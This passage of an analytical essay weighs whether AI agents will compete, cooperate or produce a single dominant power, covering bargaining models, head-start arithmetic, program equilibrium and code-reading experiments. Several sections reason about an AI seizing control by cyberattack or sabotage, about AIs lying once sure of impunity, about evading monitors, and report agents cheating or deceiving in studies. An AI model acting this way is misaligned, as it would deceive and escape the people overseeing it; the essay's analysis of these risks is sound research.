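Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that seems to offer few separate niches, yet no single species has replaced all the others. Millidge gives several reasons. An organism has a limited supply of energy, so it cannot be the best at everything. Each new species also creates opportunities for others. When one species becomes very common, rivals that specialise in countering it do better, and its advantage shrinks. Carlsmith likewise doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale, since a shark would beat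 a gorilla in water but lose on land.

Diversity alone would not preserve kindness, so the argument depends largely on the benefits of cooperation. A group whose members help one another can beat individuals who fight alone, but the group will fall apart if it cannot control cheats. Millidge explains affection as a drive that supports cooperation, and anger and envy as drives to punish those who exploit it. Human societies then developed these drives into teachable ideals such as duty, charity and justice.

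Millidge does not expect freedom from competition to be especially good for values, because agents with plenty of slack would drift at random, and most random changes produce nothing that anyone would value. This is a reason to doubt that wealth will protect good customs, but the view is hard to reconcile with the art and philosophy that people produced because they had time to spare.

Millidge does not think competition always produces cooperative values. The table lists the conditions the talk describes and how AI agents might differ from people.

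| Condition | How it supports cooperative values | How AI agents might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Similar power | Several agents together can restrain any one of them | A few agents could be much stronger than the rest |
| Gains from trade | Both sides do better by cooperating | Agents with one fixed goal each may have less to trade |
| A need to deter cheats | Groups develop norms such as honesty | Agents that can read one another's thoughts may not need such norms |
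| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Agents may remember past behaviour better than people do |
| Communication | Partners can plan together | Agents may exchange information much faster |
| Limited foresight | Agents follow general rules such as "do not steal" | Agents may be able to calculate exactly when stealing pays |

Better memory and faster communication could make AI agents more cooperative than people. Agents might also merge, so that former rivals pursue a combined goal. Millidge therefore takes seriously a future with far more cooperation than today, but the values that supported human cooperation might not survive in it.

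Competition could produce cooperation without producing honest agents. Most people cannot work out the consequences of every lie, so they learn to value honesty in general, and many then stay honest even when a lie would benefit them. An agent that can calculate the consequences each time might behave just as honestly for years, then lie the one time it is sure of getting away with it.

### When one side no longer needs the other

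People may still benefit if AI agents compete for their business. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives conditions under which a user can do well by consulting several AI agents, even if none of them fully shares the user's goals. The main condition is that some weighted average of the agents' goals is close to the user's.

Suppose a traveller cares equally about price and comfort, while one assistant cares only about price and another only about comfort. An equal mixture of the assistants' goals matches the traveller's. The paper proves that when some mixture of the agents' goals matches the user's, competition between the agents can leave the user about as well off as a perfectly aligned agent would. This condition is easier to meet with more kinds of agent to choose from, but it fails if they all share a bias, for instance if every assistant earns a commission from the same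 hotel chain.

In this result, the agents are helpful because they want to influence the user's decisions. An agent that gains nothing from those decisions doesn't have this reason to be helpful. The same problem limits Millidge's argument, because powerful agents could cooperate closely with one another and still neglect anyone too weak to help or harm them.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this as a bargain over resources. An AI that does not care about people gives them resources only in return for something it needs. If it could produce 70 percent of its output without them, it would give up at most 30 percent of the resources to keep their help. Suppose people need 10 percent of the resources to live as well as before AI. A bargain could then benefit both sides, though an AI with enough bargaining power could still hold people below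 that level. If the AI could produce 95 percent of its output without them, it would give up at most 5 percent of the resources, and no bargain could benefit both sides.

In the model, the AI's growing ability to do without people rules out such a bargain, while greater capability alone does not. Competition among AIs for human partners can raise what people receive, but only up to the limit set by how much the AIs still need them. People who compete with one another to supply what an AI needs will drive down what they receive unless they act together.

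People might keep some leverage over an AI if they can inflict losses on it, perhaps by cutting its power supply. But a loss of fixed size matters less as the AI's output grows. Mohseni compares people's position to that of American horses and mules, whose numbers collapsed after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

The comparison holds only if the AI wants what people have. If it can achieve its goals without their land, energy or materials, people lose the benefits of trade but can live much as they did before. Mohseni accepts this but argues that an AI with open-ended goals could use any resources it gets, and could outbid people for them without a war. The model assumes, without showing, that AI will become less dependent on people, and its strongest conclusions also assume that AI will have open-ended goals.

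An AI that cares about people might support them even when it doesn't need them, but this again puts it at a disadvantage against AIs that don't. Suppose that caring AIs give 20 percent of their resources to people, uncaring AIs keep everything, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. To stop the uncaring AIs from outgrowing the caring ones, monitors would have to take at least 20 percent of the uncaring AIs' resources on average.

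Monitoring becomes harder if the monitors come from the population they watch. Suppose that caring monitors catch half of all uncaring AIs and confiscate everything those AIs have, while uncaring monitors catch none. The uncaring AIs then die out if they start below 60 percent of the population, and take over if they start above it. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside that population.

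### Whether a world of pure competitors would have any value

Even if the handicaps prove decisive and only agents that pursue power and growth survive, Carlsmith thinks it may be too hasty to assume, as many people would, that such a world is worthless. Carlsmith uses consciousness to show why. The agents would need minds that could build spacecraft, solve new problems and outwit intelligent rivals.

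If any mind with the abilities that help agents win, including the ability to model itself and its surroundings, is conscious as a result, competition cannot remove consciousness without removing those abilities too. A world of pure competitors would then contain a great deal of consciousness. If consciousness is optional and uses time or energy, competition would tend to remove it, as Bostrom feared. AI Impacts describes a modest version of this, in which pressure to do tasks very cheaply forces everyone to use AI systems that are not conscious. If consciousness is optional but uses no extra time or energy, selection would neither favour nor remove it, and its survival would depend on accident or on what designers chose.

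Nobody knows which of these is right, because there is no accepted theory of what makes a system conscious. Carlsmith leaves the question open.

Other values seem less likely to survive. Carlsmith considers whether agents would feel pleasure when they get what they want, but finds this harder to believe than the case for consciousness. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, though agents could cooperate with equals and still treat the weak badly. A contest among many changing strategies might be more varied than a universe full of identical paperclips, which would partly support Millidge's point about plankton.

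Such a world might not be good even if its agents were conscious, because conscious agents can suffer. Carlsmith compares it to nature today, which some people admire and others find appalling because animals suffer so much in it. The possibility that unlimited competition would be very bad seems serious enough to Carlsmith to justify some limits, at least to prevent locusts, even though the power to enforce those limits would also be dangerous.

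## Whether one AI could pull ahead of all the rest

An AI that outgrew every rival could end wasteful competition and keep locusts in check, but it would also decide almost alone what happened to everyone else. Whether any AI could get that far ahead depends on how much ability it would gain from a head start and whether it could use that ability to take control before its rivals responded.

### How self-improvement could produce a singleton

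Palladium's essay *God Hates Singletons* rejects the expectation of a singleton, which it says rests on two assumptions. The first is that an AI able to do AI research could improve itself, then use its new abilities to improve itself further (recursive self-improvement). The second is that power concentrates because stronger parties can dominate weaker ones.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives an example in which an AI takes a year to go from human-level ability to far beyond it, and one project starts six months before the next. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI contributes more to its own improvement than its developers do, and fast for the last three. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, three months before its rival begins the fast stretch.

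Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher who did most to make this scenario a central worry of AI safety, expected much faster progress. He thought an AI might double its abilities in anywhere from seconds to hours, because it would think at roughly the speed of a computer chip. A lead of one day could then be decisive.

Millidge doubts that today's AI can improve so quickly. Language models produce a few thousand word fragments a second at most, and training a successor takes three to six months, so a project three months behind is no more than one generation behind. New chips and power stations also take months or years to build. Millidge accepts that an AI might learn to improve without retraining, as people do when they practise a skill, but still leans towards expecting several AIs of comparable strength.

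### What a head start is worth

Suppose that two AIs double their ability every *d* months and that one of them started *L* months before the other. At any later time,

leader's ability / rival's ability = 2^(*L* / *d*)

The table shows the result for a lead of three months.

| Doubling time | Leader's ability compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | about 1.2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
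| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

A three-month lead can matter very little or be almost decisive. But if the leader and its rival both keep doubling at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays constant, because the rival repeats each of the leader's steps three months later.

The ratio of the leader's ability to its rival's increases further only if the growth rate rises. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, a three-month lead gives a ratio of about 1.4 at the start. By the time the next doubling takes a month, the ratio is about 5.6, and when it takes three days, the ratio is about 9,000. If the growth rate falls instead, the ratio shrinks. When ability grows with the square of time, for example, a leader with a three-month head start is four times as able as its rival in its sixth month but only 11 percent ahead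 after five years.

Millidge suspects that returns to self-improvement diminish. Each equal gain in a language model's ability to predict text has required multiplying the resources used, and the field has kept progress steady by rapidly adding researchers and chips. This evidence comes from research done mainly by people, so it may be a poor guide to research done by AI.

Past leads have lasted months. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched it that December with DeepSeek V3, which scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 in a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis. If ability doubles every year, a seven-month lead makes the leader 1.5 times as capable as its rival. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 128 times as capable. However, comparisons of released models can miss a lead if a company keeps its best model private.

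"Ability" is also hard to measure on a scale that permits such ratios. On a test with a maximum score of 100, it is unclear what scoring eight times as high as another system would mean. The calculation makes most sense for countable output, such as the amount of research an AI completes in a month.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, doubling times should get shorter. The evidence from late 2026 is contradictory, even within one company. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on the company's newest model, found no significant acceleration of end-to-end AI research and development. AI had automated parts of the work, with people still involved.

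That same month Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company's models had started to help build their successors, according to 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links it to a faster launch schedule.

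The October statements are compatible, since AI can do a lot of a lab's work without making the whole process much faster. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half on everything else, such as choosing questions and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster, and even if coding took no time, the job would go only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis of Anthropic's researchers, and readers raised this limit in response. One also observed that easier coding lets a team test more ideas but doesn't make good ideas more common.

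Kavukcuoglu's statement is harder to reconcile with the report, unless something changed within a few weeks or Google released models faster without making faster progress. The safety report is better evidence than the interview because it sets out its findings, though it is older.

METR found much more acceleration at Anthropic, where it spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the speed-up and rules out faster growth in computing power as the explanation.

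The estimate is rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit later, in which case AI assistance explains little of its speedup.

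Data from Epoch AI, a research group, give some support to the first half of this account. Progress accelerated on three of its four measures of AI capability around the time reasoning models arrived. It did not accelerate on the fourth, which allows models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools. Progress can therefore speed up on the tasks that developers train for without speeding up elsewhere.

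Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

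This does not show that AI caused the change. The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and a large stock of computing power at once. If that explains the fast decline, the decline should end when the backlog runs out. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz mostly doubts this. Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and much of the progress between 2023 and 2025 came from that stage.

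A more direct test would be to ask an AI to invent a new training method and compare that method with the best one human researchers have found. Faster progress alone cannot show whether an AI could invent such a method, because AI may greatly speed up research by running experiments and writing code while people still supply most of the important ideas.

These findings make some acceleration likely, but not enough to decide who wins. If ability had been doubling every 12 months and now doubles every six, a three-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival instead of 1.2 times. For the same lead to produce a much larger gap, the speed-up would have to keep growing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the speed-up does compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck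 to further acceleration in that time, according to Lorica, but we can't tell from one doubling of the pace whether another will follow.

Faster AI research need not favour the leader over its rivals. If every lab can buy access to similar AI systems that do research, all of them speed up, and the leader may stay the same number of months ahead. The leader gains most if it keeps its best models for its own use.

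### From greater ability to control

A much more able AI would still need a way to gain control, and Millidge considers several. A cyberattack could delete a rival's models or secretly corrupt their training, possibly within days. Winning elections or cornering the market for chips would take years, and by then rivals a few months behind would have reached the leader's present abilities.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn this into a model in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. The model has three main quantities:

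- Attack time, *AT*, is how long an AI needs to prepare and carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival.
- Defence time, *DT*, is how long the rival needs to protect itself.
- Lag time, *LT*, is how far the rival is behind.

The leader can strike after *AT*, while the rival is safe only after *LT* + *DT*. One power therefore results when

*AT* < *DT* + *LT*

For example, if an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes three and the rival is 15 days behind the leader, the rival is ready on day 18, before the attack, and survives. If it is 60 days behind, the leader wins. The time needed to become capable of attack or defence cancels out because both AIs need it.

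Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also show how to use the model with uncertain estimates. Someone who expects a lag of months, attacks that take days and defences that take about half as long as attacks might assign a probability of at least 92 percent to an outcome with one power. With averages of 15 days for the lag, 30 days for attacks and three days for defences, and little uncertainty about any of them, the probability is only 0.3 percent, but raising the standard deviation of the lag from three days to ten, with everything else unchanged, increases it to about 13 percent.

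The main dispute is therefore about whether a decisive attack takes days. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attackers have the advantage in computer security when both sides invest little. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is a 99 percent chance that the defender has missed the flaw the attacker found. But a defender that finds and fixes 99 of them will usually be safe from an attacker that finds one. Millidge thinks defenders generally have the advantage, though perhaps not against a superintelligence. The model also requires the attacker to disable its rival permanently, and backups in many places would make that harder.

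An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, being left alone at 40 and a failed attack at 0. It does better by attacking if its chance of success is above 40 percent. If retaliation would lower the value of a failed attack to −100, the AI needs a chance above 70 percent. If failure is no worse than being left alone, any chance of success is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making failed attacks worse for the attacker.

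Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also find that AIs are less likely to attack when they do not know whether they are ahead. An AI that is behind may be defeated while it is still preparing its attack, so an AI that is unsure of its position has more reason to defend itself first. Having more rivals also discourages attacks, since the leader has to defeat all of them. With an independent 90 percent chance of defeating each of ten rivals, it would defeat all ten only about 35 percent of the time. However, they concede that having more AI projects also makes it harder for people to stop dangerous AIs from being built.

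*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that if several groups in turn held a decisive advantage, at least one would probably use it to entrench its influence. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to take over the world. But history offers little help in predicting whether a leading AI would use its advantage, because the United States had few weapons and conquest would have killed many people, while an AI might only need to sabotage some data centres.

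### When rivals join forces

A leader can be stronger than each of its rivals but weaker than all of them together. Millidge compares this to strategy games with several human players. In these games, a large empire grows faster than its neighbours, so it should eventually defeat them one by one, but the other players anticipate this and form an alliance against it.

The size of the alliance needed to outweigh a leader depends on the ratio of the leader's ability to each rival's, given in the earlier table. If abilities add up, two rivals outweigh a leader 1.2 times as able as each of them, and nine outweigh a leader eight times as able. No plausible alliance could match a leader 8,000 times as able, and with abilities doubling every week there would hardly be time to form one.

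The members of an alliance can pool their money, chips and weapons, but often not their skill. Nine average chess players who consult one another still lose to a grandmaster. An alliance would therefore do better in a long contest of resources than in a race to find one clever attack.

Rivals may act before anyone gains a decisive lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to dominance. Such threats could preserve a multipolar world, but they also risk war. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that even a credible prospect of one side taking over might provoke others, some of them with nuclear weapons, to strike first.

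An essay in Palladium objects instead that a singleton could not stay united even if it won. Its data centres, agencies and industries would have conflicting interests and no outside enemy to unite them. The essay cites theorems that limit what a formal system can prove about itself, as well as the history of states. But a power can last for centuries without proof that it will last forever. AIs may also stay united more easily than officials do, since copies can have the same goals and exchange information far faster than people can.

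### How the number of powers changes the range of futures

One power makes the future depend on a single draw. Suppose each power has a 60 percent chance of being good, and the value of the future is the share of resources that good powers hold, from 0 to 1. The average value is 0.6 however many powers there are, but the spread around it varies. For *N* powers with equal shares,

standard deviation = √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*) × *ρ*))

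where *ρ* is the correlation between any two powers, or how strongly their being good or bad goes together.

| | Average value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One power | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| Ten powers, correlation 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Ten independent powers | 0.6 | 0.15 |

With ten independent powers instead of one, good powers are unlikely to hold almost all resources or almost none. The chance that they hold no more than a tenth falls from 40 percent to about 0.2 percent, and the chance that they hold at least nine tenths falls from 60 percent to about 5 percent. Correlation between the powers undoes much of this reduction. If developers use the same training methods and those methods have a hidden flaw, all ten powers may be bad. Even with infinitely many powers, a correlation of 0.5 would leave a standard deviation of 0.35 in the share of resources held by good powers.

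The example also assumes that a good power with a tenth of the resources produces a tenth of the possible value. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reason similarly when they prefer many powers to one. They argue that if only 10 percent of superintelligences are good, people are safer with a population that includes some allies than with a single superintelligence that has a 10 percent chance of being good.

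Whether Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are right to prefer several powers to one depends on how many allies people need. If ten independent powers each have a 10 percent chance of being good, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one is good, but only about a 1 in 7,000 chance that a majority are. People would do much better with ten powers than with one if a single ally could protect them, and much worse if they needed a majority. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a long war between the powers could kill people whichever side was good, but they assume such wars are rare.

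The assumption that shares stay equal may be the least realistic, because selection would change them. If six good powers and four bad ones start with equal shares, and the bad ones grow 10 percent faster each year because they accept fewer limits, the good powers' combined share falls from 60 percent to about 18 percent after 20 years and about 1 percent after 50. In the long run, the future is bad unless all ten powers were good at the start, which has a probability of 0.6 percent. The possible futures vary even less than in the original example, but almost all of them are bad.

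If good powers grow faster instead, perhaps because others prefer to trade with them, the future is eventually good unless all ten started out bad, which has about a one in 10,000 chance of happening. If luck alone decides which power grows, and one absorbs the rest, the standard deviation returns to 0.49, the same as if there had been only one power from the start.

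## Whether AI agents could make agreements instead of competing

Rival powers might also agree to stop competing before any of them wins. Fighting destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there is usually some division that both prefer to a fight. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders nevertheless go to war, and his answer applies to AI agents and their owners as well as to states.

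### Why rational rivals fight

Suppose that two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. A would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would use up resources worth 10 in fighting it. On average, A gets 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and B gets 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A more than 50 and less than 70 is better than war for both. This range is 20 wide because the war would waste 20 in total.

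If the prize is indivisible, the sides can draw lots that give A a 60 percent chance of winning it. Assadi, who builds on Fearon's work, mentions a dispute over the throne of Spain as a case where this would help.

Hidden information can prevent the bargain. Suppose A is equally likely to be strong, with an 80 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 40 percent chance, and only A knows which. A strong A would get 70 from war and a weak A would get 30, so those amounts are the least each will accept. B makes a single offer.

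| B's offer to A | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A accepts, B keeps 70 | A fights, B gets 10 | 40 |
| 70 | A accepts, B keeps 30 | A accepts, B keeps 30 | 30 |

B does better with the low offer, although it leads to war half the time. If A is strong, it can say so, but B has no reason to believe it, because a weak A would say the same.

Proving a claim often harms the party that proves it. In Assadi's example, the United States cannot easily prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without helping an enemy to destroy them. Cryptography might eventually help, for instance through zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

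The bargain can also fail because A cannot commit to keeping it. If everyone knows, as before, that A's chance of winning is 60 percent, the two sides might agree that A gets 60. But if the prize is land or computing power, A's share makes it stronger, and its chance of winning a war for the whole prize might rise to 90 percent. A could then demand at least 80 by threatening that war, leaving B with 20 or less. B could get 30 by fighting at the start, so it fights then. A would willingly promise never to ask for more than 60, and both sides would gain if B could believe it.

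Some wars also come from misjudgement. Assadi gives the First World War as a possible example, because leaders on both sides expected a limited conflict and got a total one. AI advisers might prevent some such mistakes, but they would not help against Carlsmith's locusts, which would rather burn resources than share them.

Agreements can hold without a state to enforce them. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who were overfishing their waters until, in the 1970s, they limited the number of licences, divided the fishing area into numbered spots, drew lots for the spots, and moved one spot along each day. Anyone in the wrong place was easy to see, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. AI agents that meet only once, or cannot observe each other's actions, would need a different solution.

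### Agents that read each other's code

The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as the earlier example of two states choosing the size of their arsenals. Each player chooses once, without knowing the other's choice.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| A defects | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

As with the arsenals, both players defect and get 1, though they could have had 3.

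In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each of two players submits a program to choose a move for them, and each program can read the other before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

Two players can cooperate by each submitting a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, they get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

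This program's weakness is that it defects if the other player's code has even one extra space. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a sturdier kind of program, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof within a set length, and otherwise it defects. A program that would defect against it cannot exploit it, because there is no valid proof that such a program will cooperate.

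The outcome is less obvious when two such programs meet, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell proved in 2022 that both cooperate if the length limit is high enough. Their argument uses a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By this theorem, roughly, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The programs are designed to cooperate if there is a short enough proof that they do, so the theorem implies that such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

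Readable code makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither player gains by switching alone.

The resulting deals can also be lopsided. Suppose A's program defects a third of the time if B's program always cooperates with it, and always defects otherwise. B's program cooperates with this exact program and defects against any other. A then averages 3.67 points and B averages 2. B would prefer equal terms, but it would average at most 1 if its program ever defected against A's. Which of the many possible deals the players reach depends on which player can insist on its preferred terms.

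Real agents will seldom see each other's whole code. They may know only that they run on models from the same family, or how the other agent has answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for what its opponent might be. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation when they simulated selection among programs.

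### What language models do with each other's code

For a long time, programs could understand little of one another's code. In a 2013 tournament described in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), every entry received its opponent's source code, but the three best entries ignored it and played at random. The paper argues that language models can now understand such code.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models can predict a program's behavior by reading its code. The researchers gave models the code for 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the code did not reveal the strategies' names, and 84 percent of the time when the researchers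 replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

A rough calculation suggests that this may be accurate enough for honest agents to do better than agents that always defect. Suppose agents play the game in the table once, and each cooperates if it judges that the other would return the favour. If each judges correctly 88 percent of the time, two such agents average about 2.9 points. An agent that always defects averages about 1.5, because it fools its partner 12 percent of the time. But if it could write code that fooled its partner half the time, it would average 3, more than the honest agents. The 239 strategies came from a public library, and their programmers were not trying to fool a language model.

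Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs against each other. The agents all ran on the same model, Kimi K2, and each had one of three instructions: maximise points; maximise points without deceiving or exploiting anyone; or maximise points and deceive where it helps. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program before rewriting its own. The researchers repeated this ten times.

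The cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to the others, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Reading code may not be the main reason for these results, because the programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first match and much less later, when the agents could respond to earlier matches. People also cooperate more when they expect to meet again.

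Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to calculate which kind of agent would spread under selection. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population could end up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the starting mix. They also used a game in which players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses two points whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour. In this game, agents that simply maximised points took over from every starting mix. One possible reason is that cooperative strategies for the prisoner's dilemma are short, well known and appear in models' training data, whereas agents have to invent their own for the coin game.

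Glass used strategies written in plain English instead of code. In each round, one player, the dictator, could keep 60 units or split them equally with a recipient after reading the recipient's strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided what the dictator would do. Each of the nine strategies played all nine, including itself, as both dictator and recipient. Each extra unit added less to a player's score, so a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one.

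| Strategy | Rule | Shares given | Shares received | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59 |
| Generous | Always share | 9 | 5 | 48 |
| Selfish | Never share | 0 | 1 | 40 |

Mirror came first, and Generous and Selfish came last. The line-up favoured this result, because seven of the nine strategies depended on the text of the recipient's strategy, and Selfish could easily exploit only one opponent. The rules also prevented deception, because each strategy's decisions followed from the same text that others read, whereas an agent in a market can publish one strategy and follow another.

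Generous did badly partly because some conditional strategies punished it. One of them, Cooperation coalition, refused to share with anyone who was kind to cheats. This discourages subsidising cheats, but it also shows that a group of cooperators can exclude an agent that has never harmed anyone.

Little evidence comes from less artificial settings. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when 100 Gemini agents worked on mathematics under a shared rule against cheating, 14 percent broke the rule and about a quarter protested.

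### Deposits and jointly built enforcers

An agent can also make a promise credible by arranging a penalty for itself if it breaks the promise. Assadi discusses a proposal by the political scientist Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries signing an environmental treaty should first deposit large sums with a third party, which would keep the money of any country that broke the treaty.

A deposit could make the bargain between A and B workable. After receiving 60, A could use its new strength to demand between 80 and 100, a gain of up to 40. If A had deposited 50 and would lose it by making such a demand, A would do better to keep its word. B could then accept 40 instead of fighting for 30.

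This requires a third party that can tell when A has broken its promise and that A cannot bribe, hack or conquer. Software can already hold deposits without a bank, though Assadi says the people using it so far are mostly criminals, such as ransomware gangs. A deposit also has to be large compared with what is at stake. No sum would deter a power that could take over the world by cheating and then recover its money.

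The two sides could instead build their own enforcer. Assadi borrows the idea of "treaty bots" from Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Rivals would design these robots together to enforce an agreement without further orders. If both sides can inspect the design and neither can alter it later, A's promise no longer depends on A's goodwill.

But each side would like to hide a trap in the design. The Underhanded C Contest challenges programmers to write harmful code that looks harmless to expert readers. In the 2015 contest's scenario, two countries had agreed to inspect each other's dismantled nuclear weapons. A program would compare each object with a real warhead and output only yes or no, so that it revealed no secrets. The winning entry looked correct, but it changed how much of the data the program analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could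 use this to get credit for destroying weapons it had kept.

The trick may not have worked in a programming language that allows formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that the code meets its specification. Assadi credits this point to the researcher Lennart Heim, who adds that one side could still deceive the other about what the specification means.

Assadi has a more basic doubt about whether advanced AIs will coordinate almost perfectly by showing each other their code. If these AIs resemble today's systems, their behaviour will depend mostly on billions of trained numbers, which an AI may understand no better than a person understands their own brain. The programs in the experiments were short scripts that a person or another AI could read, but neither could read the model that wrote them.

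An opaque agent can still hand a particular decision to a readable program. For example, two shipping companies' agents could let a short script divide a set of routes between them, and each could check the script. But the script would bind them only on the routes, so an agent that wanted to cheat could keep to the agreed division and still sabotage the other company's ships.

Assadi also thinks it is too early to be very confident that technology will favour transparency over deception. AI that is better at finding traps in code is likely to be better at writing them too. Agents might redesign themselves to be easier to read so that others will deal with them, but this benefits them only if being able to make deals is worth more than what they give up.

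### Copies and mergers

Near-identical copies might cooperate without any of these devices. If two copies of one program face the same choice with the same information, they choose the same thing. In the prisoner's dilemma, they therefore either both cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each.

Suppose the agents are similar but not identical, and they make the same choice with probability *c*. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of the other's expects 3*c* from cooperating and *c* + 5(1 − *c*) from defecting. Cooperating is better when *c* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

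Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice causes. Its choice does not cause its copy's choice, so it should defect even against the copy. Whether copies cooperate therefore depends on how they reason, which developers may influence through training.

Copies often have different jobs as well. Two copies of a personal agent bidding for the same car have different instructions, budgets and users. They may predict each other easily, but each is trying to get the car for its own user.

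Agents might even merge. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argues that people need markets, institutions and negotiation partly because they cannot combine into one big human. AI models that could share their internal states directly might combine into one larger model instead of trading as people would have to.

The merged agent would need a goal that both sides accept, and the wording matters. Suppose one agent wants paperclips, the other wants staples, both products cost the same, and the agents agree to weight their goals 60 to 40. A successor that maximises

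0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × staples

would make only paperclips, because each one adds more to the total than a staple would. A successor that maximises

paperclips^0.6 × staples^0.4

would spend 60 percent of its resources on paperclips and 40 percent on staples. The staple-maker should refuse the first formula and could accept the second.

In an ordinary bargain, one agent can come back later with new demands. A merger removes that danger because the two agents no longer exist separately. But each agent has to be sure, before merging, that the successor will really have the agreed goal, since a hidden trap would be permanent. Each also has a reason to exaggerate its strength beforehand so that its own interests get more weight in that goal.

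### Cheaper bargaining and larger organisations

Economists have studied a question similar to Fearon's in nonviolent disputes. In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that people affected by a nuisance could bargain their way to an efficient result if bargaining took no time or money. In practice it takes both, and many worthwhile deals never happen.

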